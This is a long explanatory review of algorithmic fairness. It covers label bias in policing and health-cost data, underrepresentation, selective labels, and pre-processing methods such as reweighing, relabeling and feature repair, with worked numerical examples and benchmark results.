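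Public opinion still matters to anyone running a system that needs public acceptance. The Employment Service ranked people by ethnic group for ten years before Congress banned the practice, and the agency might have foreseen the reaction if it had surveyed the public. Surveys can also reveal considerations that a measure leaves out. Participants in Tong and colleagues' study wanted to know why the groups differed, which comparing accuracy cannot explain.

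But a preference based on a factual mistake is a poor guide, however many people share it. People who like unawareness because they think it guarantees equal treatment might change their minds after seeing how a postcode can reveal race. Even if a majority wants both equal error rates and calibrated scores, the impossibility theorems show that a system usually can't provide both.

Majorities can also be unfair to the people a system affects most. Most participants in these experiments had nothing at stake, and Morse and colleagues cite research in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it had judged them favorably. In Lima and colleagues' experiments, two-thirds of the participants were white. If a court had polled the participants to choose its bail algorithm, white people's views would have outweighed those of the minorities whom the affirmative version was mainly meant to help.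 Saxena and colleagues accept that polls alone should not decide which definition to use.

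## What would it mean for a dataset to be unbiased?

A dataset can be biased only in relation to something it should match, so anyone who wants to remove the bias has to assume that standard is right. When Cleary tested the SAT, she treated college grades as the truth, so she could find bias in the test but never in the grades. A list of every arrest in a county may be a perfect record of arrests, but it is a biased record of crime if police watch some neighborhoods more closely than others. Even a perfect record of crime would differ from the record of a county where nobody had grown up poor.

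*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses an international standard's definition of data bias, which covers any property of data that, if unaddressed, leads to AI systems that perform better or worse for different groups. But people measure performance in different ways, so each definition of fairness calls for a different dataset. The table shows what each definition requires of the data for a model that reproduced the data perfectly to count as fair.

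| Definition of fairness | What the data would need |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same share of positive labels in each group |
| Equalized odds, predictive parity, calibration | Each person's true outcome, however large the gap between groups |
| Individual fairness | Features that describe the relevant traits equally well for everyone |
| Counterfactual fairness | Labels that would be the same if a person's protected attribute were different |

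Suppose a lender's records correctly show that 80 percent of older borrowers and 60 percent of younger ones repaid. These labels need no correction under equalized odds, but they violate demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Label bias arises when a dataset records a substitute for the outcome that matters and the substitute is systematically wrong. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, 2016) summarizes an experiment on this by William Isaac and Kristian Lum, a statistician at the group. They used police records from Oakland, California, to simulate the daily advice of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur the next day. For 2011, the program chose places that already had disproportionately many arrests in 2010. Police who followed the advice would have targeted Black people at roughly twice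 the rate of white people, according to the American Mathematical Society, although estimates of illegal drug use were similar for both groups. Those officers would then have made more arrests in the same places and added them to the data.

Because drug arrests depend so much on where police look, many researchers prefer arrests for violent crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined whether these are more reliable. It used data on about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one offender and one victim, that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. The records include the offender's race even if nobody made an arrest, so the researchers could calculate arrest rates for Black and white offenders.

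Within states, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests per crime in areas with a larger share of Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and that Black communities with a history of heavy policing may cooperate less with police. A model trained on robbery arrests could therefore underestimate the risk from Black offenders, which is the opposite of the problem in Oakland.

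Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found that the bias they measured in the COMPAS data was similar to earlier estimates of bias in arrests. They consider this a strong indication, though not proof, that the arrests are the source of the bias. But the label in those data is a new arrest for any offense, so it may contain errors in both directions, and applying the same correction to everyone could make some of those errors worse.

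*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores, points out that many crimes go unreported. Nobody can therefore check the arrests against a complete list of crimes. Some researchers assume that their records are complete. For example, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) treats the crimes in Baltimore's database as all the crimes that happened, though it acknowledges that this is untrue.

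Label bias can also make extra information harmful. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compare two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If police catch half of all offenses there and a quarter elsewhere, two arrests suggest about four offenses for the person in the heavily policed neighborhood and eight for the other. A model that uses the neighborhood will predict new arrests better, because people there are more likely to be caught. But it will rate the person who probably committed fewer offenses as the greater risk.

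Leaving out the neighborhood would therefore improve predictions of crime, as long as where people live has little effect on whether they offend. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this with data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies, but they had to simulate the crimes. Whether including the neighborhood made predictions better or worse depended on how they assumed it was related to crime, which they could not determine from the arrest data.

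### When cost stands for need

Label bias is easier to demonstrate in medicine because hospitals have other evidence of how sick people are. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The software uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3 percent of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enroll others above the 55th percentile.

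Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with the patients' later costs and health. The scores were well calibrated for cost. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But the scores were poor predictions of need. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Tests of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

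The bills were accurate, but they reflected the care people had received. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may have more trouble getting transport or time off work, and Black patients trust the health system less on average. To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

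They then trained three new models on the hospital's records, changing only the label, and looked at the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Share of all costs these patients account for | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of these patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
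| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, while each model remained reasonably good at finding both expensive and sick patients. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health and cost, this excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

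Predicting cost made some sense, because health systems run these programs partly to save money. The data counted as biased only once someone decided that need mattered more. A count of recorded conditions is a better label, but it leaves out illnesses that doctors haven't diagnosed, so it may still understate Black patients' need if they see doctors less often.

A health system that has only cost data can still improve how it selects patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital's data to train two models to predict cost. One used all the available data, and the other left out past costs and demographic details. The model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients, regardless of the program's size.

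### Who is in the data

A dataset with correct labels can still be biased if it contains too few people from some groups. *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buolamwini and Gebru traced the gap to training data with too few women and too few darker-skinned people, and the gap has since shrunk.

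According to the encyclopedia, some researchers instead blamed the use of celebrity photographs in training. Famous women tend to wear more makeup than other women, so the systems learned to treat makeup as a sign that a face was female. This worked less well on women who were not famous. The developers needed photographs of such women. Adding more celebrities would not have solved the problem, even with equal numbers of women and men.

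People who ask for "representative" data may want a sample that mirrors the population or one with enough people from each group, and these can conflict. Suppose 90 percent of a city's residents have lighter skin and 10 percent have darker skin, and a system needs about 500 photographs of each group to work well. A sample of 1,000 that mirrors the city has only 100 photographs of darker-skinned people, too few for the system to work equally well on both groups. A sample with 500 of each is better for training but overrepresents darker-skinned people. If the finished system makes errors on 2 percent of lighter faces and 10 percent of darker ones, it will fail on 6 percent of the balanced sample but only 2.8 percent of the city's residents, so the balanced sample gives a biased estimate of the overall error rate.

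How much a shortage matters also depends on the task. Ceccon and colleagues altered the training data in seven datasets, on subjects including income, credit, recidivism and skin conditions. They removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of the group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones, or varied how strongly the other features revealed group membership. They found that removing people caused less unfairness than researchers usually assume, and that wrong labels combined with strong proxies for group membership could be much worse. The first result makes sense if, for example, debt predicts default in much the same way for everyone, because a model can then learn about one group from another. It can't do this as easily with faces that look different across groups.

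The researchers tested their models on data they had left undamaged, which they call unbiased. But in COMPAS, one of the seven datasets, the original label records whether a person was arrested again, so those test data are unbiased only if one accepts arrests as the target.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Similarly, a court that keeps a defendant in jail can't observe whether he would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, which can hide or even reverse a gap between groups.

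Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people apply for loans, and 70 of the older applicants and 60 of the younger ones would repay. A loan officer who distrusts young people lends to 80 of the older applicants but only to the 20 younger ones who impress him most.

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay if everyone got a loan | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Got a loan and repaid | 64 of 80 | 19 of 20 |
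| Repayment rate in the records | 80% | 95% |

The records make younger people look like safer borrowers than older people because the officer held them to a higher standard. If he judged them partly on things he never wrote down, such as how they spoke in an interview, a model trained on the records will overestimate how likely other young applicants are to repay. If he turned away every young person without a bank account, the records contain no evidence about whether such people repay, and a model that keeps rejecting them will never produce any.

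Ten more years of records from the same loan officer would still not show whether the applicants he rejected would have repaid. To find out, the lender has to grant some loans it would normally refuse, preferably to applicants chosen at random, and accept that some will default. This is expensive for the lender and can leave the borrowers who default in debt. A court has even less freedom to experiment, since it would have to release people it considers dangerous.

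### Accurate records of an unjust world

People can object to a dataset even when all its labels are correct. If prejudiced employers keep members of a group out of work, and some miss loan payments as a result, a lender's records of those missed payments are accurate but reflect the employers' prejudice. Friedman and Nissenbaum called this pre-existing bias in 1996 because it begins in social institutions and attitudes before anyone builds a computer system.

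Such records are biased in comparison with the records that would exist if employers had not discriminated. A lender might make that comparison because it does not want to compound an injustice, but it cannot tell from its files alone that it should.

### Are people as the data show them?

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the construct space, which contains the traits that should count in a decision, from the observed space, which contains the available measurements. A college may care about grit, meaning perseverance toward a goal, but it sees only an applicant's answers to a survey about grit. An employer wants someone who knows the job but sees years of experience. A parole board that worries about a prisoner's inclination to commit crime may see his family's criminal history.

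Friedler and colleagues define fairness by the construct space, so that applicants with similar grit should receive similar decisions. A computer has only the survey answers, so its designer must assume something about how they relate to grit. One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get", which means that the recorded difference between any two people is close to the real one:

|d(p, q) − d̂(p̂, q̂)| ≤ ε

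Here d(p, q) is the real distance between two people in the traits that matter, d̂(p̂, q̂) is the distance between their records, and ε is a small number such as 0.01. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups have similar underlying traits, so any gap between groups in the records is distortion.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies both assumptions to outcomes. Y′ is the outcome that matters, such as committing a crime, and Y is the recorded outcome, such as an arrest. "What you see is what you get" means that Y′ = Y, and "we're all equal" means that Y′ is independent of the protected attribute A.

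Friedler and colleagues showed that a system can guarantee fair treatment of similar individuals only if the data accurately reflect the people they describe, an assumption they call "what you see is what you get". Preventing discrimination between groups, as they define it, instead requires assuming that the groups don't differ in the relevant underlying traits, which they call "we're all equal". This explains why people with the same data recommend different measures. Someone who trusts arrest records will want risk scores to match them in each group, while someone who thinks the groups offend at equal rates will see the gap in arrests as an error and want equal scores.

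The data can't settle which of them is right. Suppose a county's records cover 1,000 people in each of two groups and show that police arrested 500 people in group A and 300 in group B. If police arrest only people who have offended, each of these situations would produce exactly those records:

| | Offenders in group A | Share arrested | Offenders in group B | Share arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
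| What you see is what you get | 500 | 100% | 300 | 100% |
| We're all equal | 600 | 83% | 600 | 50% |
| Neither | 625 | 80% | 400 | 75% |

In each group, the recorded rate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of offenders whom police arrest, which gives one equation with two unknowns. Records on a million more people would make the figures of 50 and 30 percent more precise but wouldn't separate the two unknowns. Adding prior arrests as a feature wouldn't help, because the same police force made them. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out more generally in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many causal models can produce the same dataset, so anyone choosing between them needs experiments, expert knowledge or assumptions besides the data.

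Evidence from outside the dataset can narrow the choice, as estimates of drug use did for Oakland and laboratory tests did for the hospital patients. The answer also affects how much the impossibility theorems matter. If both groups really offend at the same rate, a score can be calibrated and have equal error rates for actual crime, but it will probably seem to fail one of these tests when an auditor checks it against arrests.

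A luck egalitarian could instead treat "we're all equal" as a principle for making decisions. They would accept that two groups currently differ, but refuse to count unchosen differences against anyone. No measurement could refute this view, because it is a moral claim.

### What each problem calls for

These problems can all occur in one dataset, such as that of the lender whose records show that 80 percent of older borrowers and 60 percent of younger ones repaid their loans. If staff quietly forgave late payments by older customers, the lender needs to measure repayment better. If it has lent to too few young people to predict their repayment accurately, it needs more data about them. If its staff rejected most young applicants, it can get the missing data only by making loans it would once have refused. A gap may remain because young people have trouble finding steady work. Whether to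 hold that against them is a moral decision, and the lender can't avoid it by collecting more data.

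## How is bias removed from a dataset before training?

Pre-processing means changing a dataset before training a model on it. Before doing this, an employer or lender has to decide what the data should look like. Most of the methods are based on the idea that every group should have the same share of favorable outcomes. The table lists the main methods for data in rows and columns and the definition of fairness each one uses.

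| Method | What it changes | Definition of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting features | Columns | Unawareness, or demographic parity if proxies go too |
| Relabeling | Labels | Demographic parity |
| Reweighing and resampling | How much each record counts | Demographic parity |
| Aligning features | Feature values | Demographic parity |
| Learned representations | All features | Usually demographic parity, with some individual fairness |
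| Optimized transformation | Features and labels | Demographic parity, with a limit on changes to each person's record |
| Causal repair | Records or values | The protected attribute may affect the outcome only through approved features |
| Synthetic data | Records | Usually demographic parity |
| Collecting new data | Adds records | None built in; the aim is accuracy |

The invented hiring round illustrates several of them. It had 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified in group A and 20 in group B. Suppose the employer has since learned who was qualified and wants to train a new model on the 200 applicants' records.

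### Deleting, relabeling and reweighing

The employer could delete the column that records group membership. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tried this with decision trees, which sort people by a series of simple questions. On Dutch census data about occupations, deleting sex cut the gap in favorable predictions between men and women from 35 points to 18. On American census data about income, the gap stayed at about 17 points. The American data include a column that identifies husbands and wives, from which a model can infer the sex of married people. Removing closely related columns as well, which is called suppression, would lose information about who is qualified.

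Kamiran and Calders proposed three methods that keep the columns. Relabeling, which they call massaging, begins with an ordinary model that scores everyone's chance of a favorable label. The employer then changes the labels of the highest-scoring unqualified people in group B and the lowest-scoring qualified people in group A. The number of labels to change in each group is

M = gap × n_a × n_b / n

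where n_a and n_b are the sizes of the groups and n is the total. Here M = 0.3 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 15, so 15 people in group B become "qualified" and 15 in group A become "unqualified". Both groups then have 35 qualified members. Choosing borderline cases keeps the damage to accuracy small. But if the original labels were right, 30 of the 200 are now wrong, and a model that reproduced the new labels perfectly would be only 85 percent accurate.

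Relabeling can also close one gap while widening another. In Kamiran and Calders's example of ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women succeeded, so swapping the labels of one man and one woman makes the rates equal. The woman who gains a favorable label is a native of the country, and the man who loses his is not. The swap therefore raises the number of natives with favorable labels from five of six to all six, and lowers the number of non-natives with them from one of four to none. To avoid this, the employer would have to treat each combination of sex and ethnicity as a separate group.

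Reweighing leaves every label alone and changes how much each record counts in training. The weight for people in group a with label y is

weight = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

The top of the fraction is the share of the dataset these people would make up if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is their actual share. Half of the applicants belong to group A and 35 percent of all applicants are qualified, so qualified members of group A would make up 17.5 percent of the dataset. They actually make up 25 percent, which gives a weight of 0.175 / 0.25 = 0.7.

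| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 50 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Group A, unqualified | 50 | 1.3 | 65 |
| Group B, qualified | 20 | 1.75 | 35 |
| Group B, unqualified | 80 | 0.8125 | 65 |

Both weighted base rates are now 35 percent. During training, a mistake about a qualified person in group B counts two and a half times as much as one about a qualified person in group A.

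Reweighing leaves every record unchanged, which makes it seem gentler than relabeling, but both methods treat the original gap as distortion. The formula uses no evidence about where the gap came from. If supervisors had underrated group B and half of its members were qualified, reweighing would raise group B's rate too little and lower group A's for no reason. If the original rates of 50 and 20 percent were correct, the weighted data would misstate both.

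Kamiran and Calders consider several situations. In one, companies have favored white men for senior jobs, so their hiring records are biased. In another, a bank cannot observe whether a borrower's family could help with the mortgage, so it uses ethnicity as a stand-in. The bank's repayment records may be accurate, but Kamiran and Calders still want equal rates across ethnic groups because they consider ethnic profiling wrong even when it predicts well. The reason for changing the bank's data is therefore moral, while the hiring case also involves a factual error.

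Some learning algorithms cannot use weights, including nearest-neighbor methods, which classify a person by looking up the most similar past cases. With these algorithms, the employer can resample the data until the groups have the sizes in the last column of the table, by dropping some records and duplicating others. Uniform sampling picks the records to drop or duplicate at random, while preferential sampling picks borderline ones, on the theory that prejudice is most likely to have affected close cases. Either way, 20 real people now represent 35, so any peculiarities they have count for more.

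### Rewriting the features

Reweighing and relabeling leave the features as they were. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, did the opposite, changing the features and keeping the labels. Their method replaces each person's value with the value at the same rank in a distribution midway between the groups:

new value = F_m⁻¹(F_a(x))

F_a(x) is the person's rank within their own group, and F_m⁻¹ converts that rank into a value in the middle distribution. In the researchers' invented example, women average 550 on the SAT with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The middle distribution has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. An employer worried about losing accuracy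 can choose a partial repair. Moving each score halfway to its fully repaired value would give the woman about 688 and the man about 563.

This keeps the order of people within each group, but it assumes that people at the same rank in different groups are equally good. The US Employment Service made the same assumption when it ranked job seekers within their own ethnic group. Feldman and colleagues compare their method to a Texas rule that admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the state university. That rule ranks students within their school instead of within their race.

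The method handles one feature at a time, so combinations of features can still reveal the group. Suppose half of each group has a degree and half has a driver's license. In group A, the people with degrees have the licenses, while in group B, the people without degrees have them. Neither column differs between the groups, but together they identify everyone's group. The method also needs values that can be ordered, so Feldman and colleagues dropped columns with unordered values from their experiments.

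Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replaced all the features at once. Their program invents a small number of prototypes, which are imaginary typical people, and describes each real person by their probabilities of belonging to each prototype. Someone close to a prototype has a high probability of belonging to it. The program places the prototypes so as to minimize

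L = A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

L_z is the difference between the groups' average probabilities of belonging to each prototype, L_x is the information lost about people's original features, and L_y is the error in predicting the label. The designer chooses their weights, A_z, A_x and A_y. Minimizing L_z promotes demographic parity. The method also gives some individual fairness, because people with similar features get similar descriptions.

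Two groups can have the same average score and still be admitted at different rates. Suppose there are two prototypes, with scores of 0.9 and 0.2. Each person in group A has a 60 percent probability of belonging to the first and a 40 percent probability of belonging to the second. In group B, 60 percent of people certainly belong to the first and the rest certainly belong to the second. Both groups average 0.62, but everyone in group A scores exactly 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 admits all of group A and only 60 percent of group B. Randomly assigning each person to one prototype according to these probabilities would make the admission rates equal, but chance would then partly decide people's applications.

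Later researchers trained a second model, called an adversary, to guess people's group from the new features, and adjusted the features until the adversary failed. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) matched demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity to different training objectives for the adversary. The objective for equalized odds still assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct.

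Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, changed features and labels together. Their program searches for random changes that keep the dataset as a whole as close as possible to the original, subject to two limits. The rate of each label may differ between groups by no more than a chosen percentage, and the expected change to any one person's record must stay below a set amount. Without the second limit, the program could replace every record with one drawn at random from the whole dataset. This would equalize the groups perfectly, but an employer could not use the records to learn anything about individual applicants.

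The researchers tried this on about 5,000 of the records ProPublica had collected on COMPAS, and allowed the groups' rates to differ by about 10 percent.

| | Recorded as reoffending, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The rates only fell because the researchers had set a huge penalty for recording a non-reoffender as a reoffender. For young Black men who had reoffended, the most common change was to record that they hadn't. The next most common was to move them from the under-25 category to the one for ages 25 to 45. Moving some younger reoffenders into that older category also raised the recorded rate among white men aged 25 to 45 with one to three prior crimes. Calmon and colleagues offered this as a technical demonstration and left the social questions aside. Whether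 the new records are better depends on how far arrests had misrepresented these men's behavior, which the program cannot estimate.

Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, applied four of these methods to the same datasets and examined the results before training any model. Reweighing reduced the gap in labels to zero every time. The version of the prototype method they used also replaced the labels, and on German credit data it marked all 1,000 applicants as good risks, which closes the gap but makes the data useless to a bank. The researchers judged the method of Feldman and colleagues insufficient because the gap in labels had not changed. However, that method never alters the labels, so this measure cannot show whether it worked.

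### Keeping the gaps that seem justified

Someone who objects to only part of a gap needs a more selective method. In *Capuchin* (2019), the user divides the features into inadmissible ones and admissible ones, which may affect the outcome even if they are related to the protected attribute. The paper's standard, justifiable fairness, allows the protected attribute to influence the outcome only through admissible features.

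Suppose a warehouse treats physical strength as an admissible basis for hiring and sex as an inadmissible one. It hired 16 of 20 strong men and 8 of 20 strong women. One could repair these records by deleting four hired men and four rejected women, then inserting four rejected men and four hired women, so that 12 of the 20 strong applicants of each sex are recorded as hired. After a similar repair for weaker applicants, sex would no longer predict hiring among people of equal strength. If fewer women than men are strong, the overall hiring gap would shrink but not disappear, and the remaining gap is fair by this standard.

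*Capuchin* looks for the smallest set of insertions and deletions that achieves this. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) notes that finding the smallest repair is computationally hard even for simpler rules about a database. In *CausalPre*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025) warn that a repair that only breaks statistical links can damage the rest of the data. In their illustration, the repaired records imply that all women are weak and all men are strong. Their program instead estimates what the data would look like if sex affected hiring only through admissible features, then edits the records to match. It works from small overlapping sets of columns, because a whole table has too many possible combinations of values.

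Neither program needs a complete causal diagram, which makes them easier to use than counterfactual fairness. But users still have to decide which attributes are admissible. For example, a warehouse that has bought lifting equipment may no longer have a good reason to consider applicants' strength, and users can't determine that from its old hiring records.

### Making or collecting more records

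An employer can also train a model on synthetic records. In a generative adversarial network, one program generates records and is trained until a second program can no longer reliably distinguish them from real ones. Adding a penalty for gaps between groups produces realistic records with more equal outcomes. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) describes one such program, FairTabGAN, and another, MultiFair, which blends the records of real people from different groups. For example, blending an applicant who has ten years' experience with one who has four might produce a record with seven.

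Synthetic records can balance a dataset, but they contain no new facts. A program can generate 2,000 variations on the records of 20 qualified people from group B, but these provide no evidence of how applicants of a kind the employer has never hired would have performed.

To learn that, the employer has to hire some of them, just as a lender has to make some loans it would normally refuse. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) worked out how to limit the cost in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*. Suppose a lender normally requires a credit score of 650. Under their method, it might also approve a random tenth of applicants who score between 600 and 650, but still reject everyone below 600. As repayments come in, the lender updates its estimates for each group and moves both cut-offs. The researchers proved that the estimates approach the true values if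 scores in each group cluster around a single peak.

They also suggest cheaper trials, such as a very small loan or an internship. These are less informative, since someone who can repay $200 may still default on $20,000. In their model, full-sized loans correct the data faster but cost the lender more under certain conditions.

Yang and colleagues do not say which definition of fairness the lender should adopt. Their method makes the records more accurate, whatever gap between groups that reveals. If older borrowers really do repay more often, more data will confirm it, while reweighing would remove the difference from the training data.

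### What repaired data can guarantee

The strongest guarantee applies when the new features, taken together, are independent of the protected attribute. Both groups then have the same mix of feature values, so any model that uses only those features will produce the same mix of predictions for both, which satisfies demographic parity.

Feldman and colleagues reversed this reasoning to make a test. In the original hiring round, the model accepted 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Someone who saw only its decisions could guess "group A" for everyone accepted and "group B" for everyone rejected. They would be wrong about 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, an average of 35 percent, compared with 50 percent for tossing a coin. Whenever the acceptance rates differ, the decisions can be used in this way to guess the group better than by chance. So if no one can guess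 the group from the features better than by chance, no decision based on those features can accept one group at a higher rate than the other.

However, features that reveal even a little about the group can still allow unequal acceptance rates. Feldman and colleagues wanted each group's acceptance rate to be more than 80 percent of the favored group's. An employer that accepts 20 percent of group B breaks this rule if it accepts 25 percent or more of group A. At 25 percent, the guessing method would be wrong 47.5 percent of the time on average. To rule out a violation, the employer has to show that every possible way of guessing does worse than that. One program's failure to guess the group doesn't prove that a better one would fail too. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* similarly limits the gap in acceptance rates using mutual information, a measure of how much the features reveal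 about the group.

Making features independent of group membership does not give equalized odds, which conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ. Suppose the repaired features rank everyone perfectly within their own group, and the employer accepts the top 35 from each. In group A, the employer accepts 35 of the 50 qualified applicants and no unqualified ones, so the true positive rate is 70 percent. In group B, it accepts all 20 qualified applicants and 15 of the 80 unqualified ones, so the true positive rate is 100 percent.

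Reweighing guarantees much less, because it makes only the label independent of the group. Suppose the employer's one feature is a skills test, which 40 of the 50 qualified and 10 of the 50 unqualified people in group A passed. In group B, 16 of the 20 qualified and 4 of the 80 unqualified people passed. In the original data, 80 percent of the people who passed and 11 percent of those who failed were qualified. In the reweighted data, the figures are 78 and 11 percent. An employer who accepts people with at least a 50 percent probability of being qualified will therefore make the same decisions as before, accepting everyone who passed, which is 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B.

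Reweighing works better against a feature that predicts the label only through the group. Suppose 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B live in the north of the city, and within each group, where people live is unrelated to whether they are qualified. In the original data, 44 percent of northerners and 26 percent of southerners are qualified. After reweighing, both figures are 35 percent, so address alone no longer predicts qualification. But a model can still combine address with the test result. Among people who passed the test, 72 percent of northerners and 84 percent of southerners count as qualified in the weighted data, so address has become a proxy that favors group B.

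Calmon and colleagues pointed out that if a model cannot use the protected attribute, equal label rates carry over to its predictions only if knowing the group adds no information about the label once the features are known. Reweighing does not ensure this. In the reweighted test results, 68 percent of the people who passed in group A count as qualified, compared with 90 percent in group B. Calmon and colleagues can add the condition to their search, but doing so makes the best solution much harder to find.

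### Promises about models that other people train

Often one organization repairs a dataset and another uses it. Zemel and colleagues imagined an impartial party that prepares the data and a vendor that trains a model on it. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) similarly separates a data producer from a data user who sees only the cleaned version.

A publisher that makes every feature independent of the protected attribute can guarantee demographic parity for any model the user chooses. Sohn and colleagues argue that this removes more information than necessary, because only the predictions have to be independent. Their program therefore trains its own model while it changes the data, and penalizes any correlation between that model's predictions and the protected attribute. Their measure of correlation ranges from 0 (complete independence) to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships.

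They then worked out what happens when a user trains a different model on the result. If "improvement" means the fall in this correlation,

user's improvement ≥ publisher's improvement − G − D − C/λ

G is how much more strongly the publisher's model was correlated with the protected attribute before any repair than the user's model would have been. D measures how much the two models' predictions disagree on the repaired data. C increases as the data is changed more and as the two kinds of model differ more in accuracy on the original data. λ is the weight the publisher gave to fairness.

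The result is useful because it shows what the fairness of a user's model depends on, but the guarantee is loose. D equals √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' predictions. Even if ρ is 0.98, D is 0.2, so a publisher that had cut its own model's correlation with race from 0.35 to 0.05 could guarantee an improvement of only 0.10, ignoring the other terms. If ρ is 0.9, D is about 0.45 and the publisher can't guarantee any improvement. The publisher also can't calculate G or D without knowing which model the user will train.

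The promise holds only under several conditions. The publisher's type of model must be flexible enough to include the user's. Small changes in the features must not cause jumps in predictions, a condition the researchers admit may exclude popular methods based on decision trees. Users may combine the published features into new ones, but they may not add outside data, since one extra column could reveal everyone's group. Finally, each new applicant's data must go through the same transformation, which requires knowing the applicant's race or sex.

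### Before, during or after training

An engineer can also leave the data unchanged and either add a penalty for unfairness during training or adjust the finished model's decisions, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group. Sohn and colleagues found that penalties during training gave a slightly better balance of accuracy and fairness than their own method. This is expected, because the penalties act directly on the model that will make the predictions. Adjusting decisions requires only scores and past outcomes, so a company can do it with a model it bought, but the company usually has to know each person's group when it makes a decision.

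Pre-processing suits an organization that controls the data but not the training, such as a statistics office or a company with old software that nobody can safely modify. It is also easy to try, because the free toolkit AIF360 includes reweighing and the optimized transformation, and Fairlearn, another toolkit, offers a prototype method based on demographic parity.

This convenience carries a risk that the other two approaches avoid by leaving the records unchanged. Someone who later uses the relabeled hiring data to find out how many people in group B need training will count 35 qualified people where the employer found 20. Kamiran and Calders changed only the training data and tested their models on untouched records, which an organization can no longer do if it discards its original labels.

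## Does a model trained on repaired data turn out fairer?

To test a repair, researchers train one model on the original data and another on the repaired data, then compare their predictions about people in neither training set. Repairs often narrow the gap they are meant to narrow, but many make almost no difference. The comparison can also mislead if the test data are biased.

### Tests on many datasets

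Oldfield and colleagues built FairPrep, a 2025 benchmark that covers four pre-processing methods and five datasets and measures each trained model at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. They reported results for trained models in only one case, logistic regression on American census income data, with reweighing. Reweighing kept the gap between groups in positive predictions closer to zero across the thresholds, though the gap in error rates still fluctuated. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, stayed about the same. This is a good result for reweighing, but one dataset and one kind of model can't show how often to expect it.

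A repair can also improve one measure of fairness without improving another. On the COMPAS data, the prototype method cut the number of positive labels among 5,278 people from 2,795 to 161. The difference between the groups' shares of positive labels fell from 13.5 percentage points to 0.8, mainly because few people still had a positive label, but the ratio of the two shares stayed at 0.79. The optimized transformation kept the number of positive labels almost the same and raised the ratio to 0.91.

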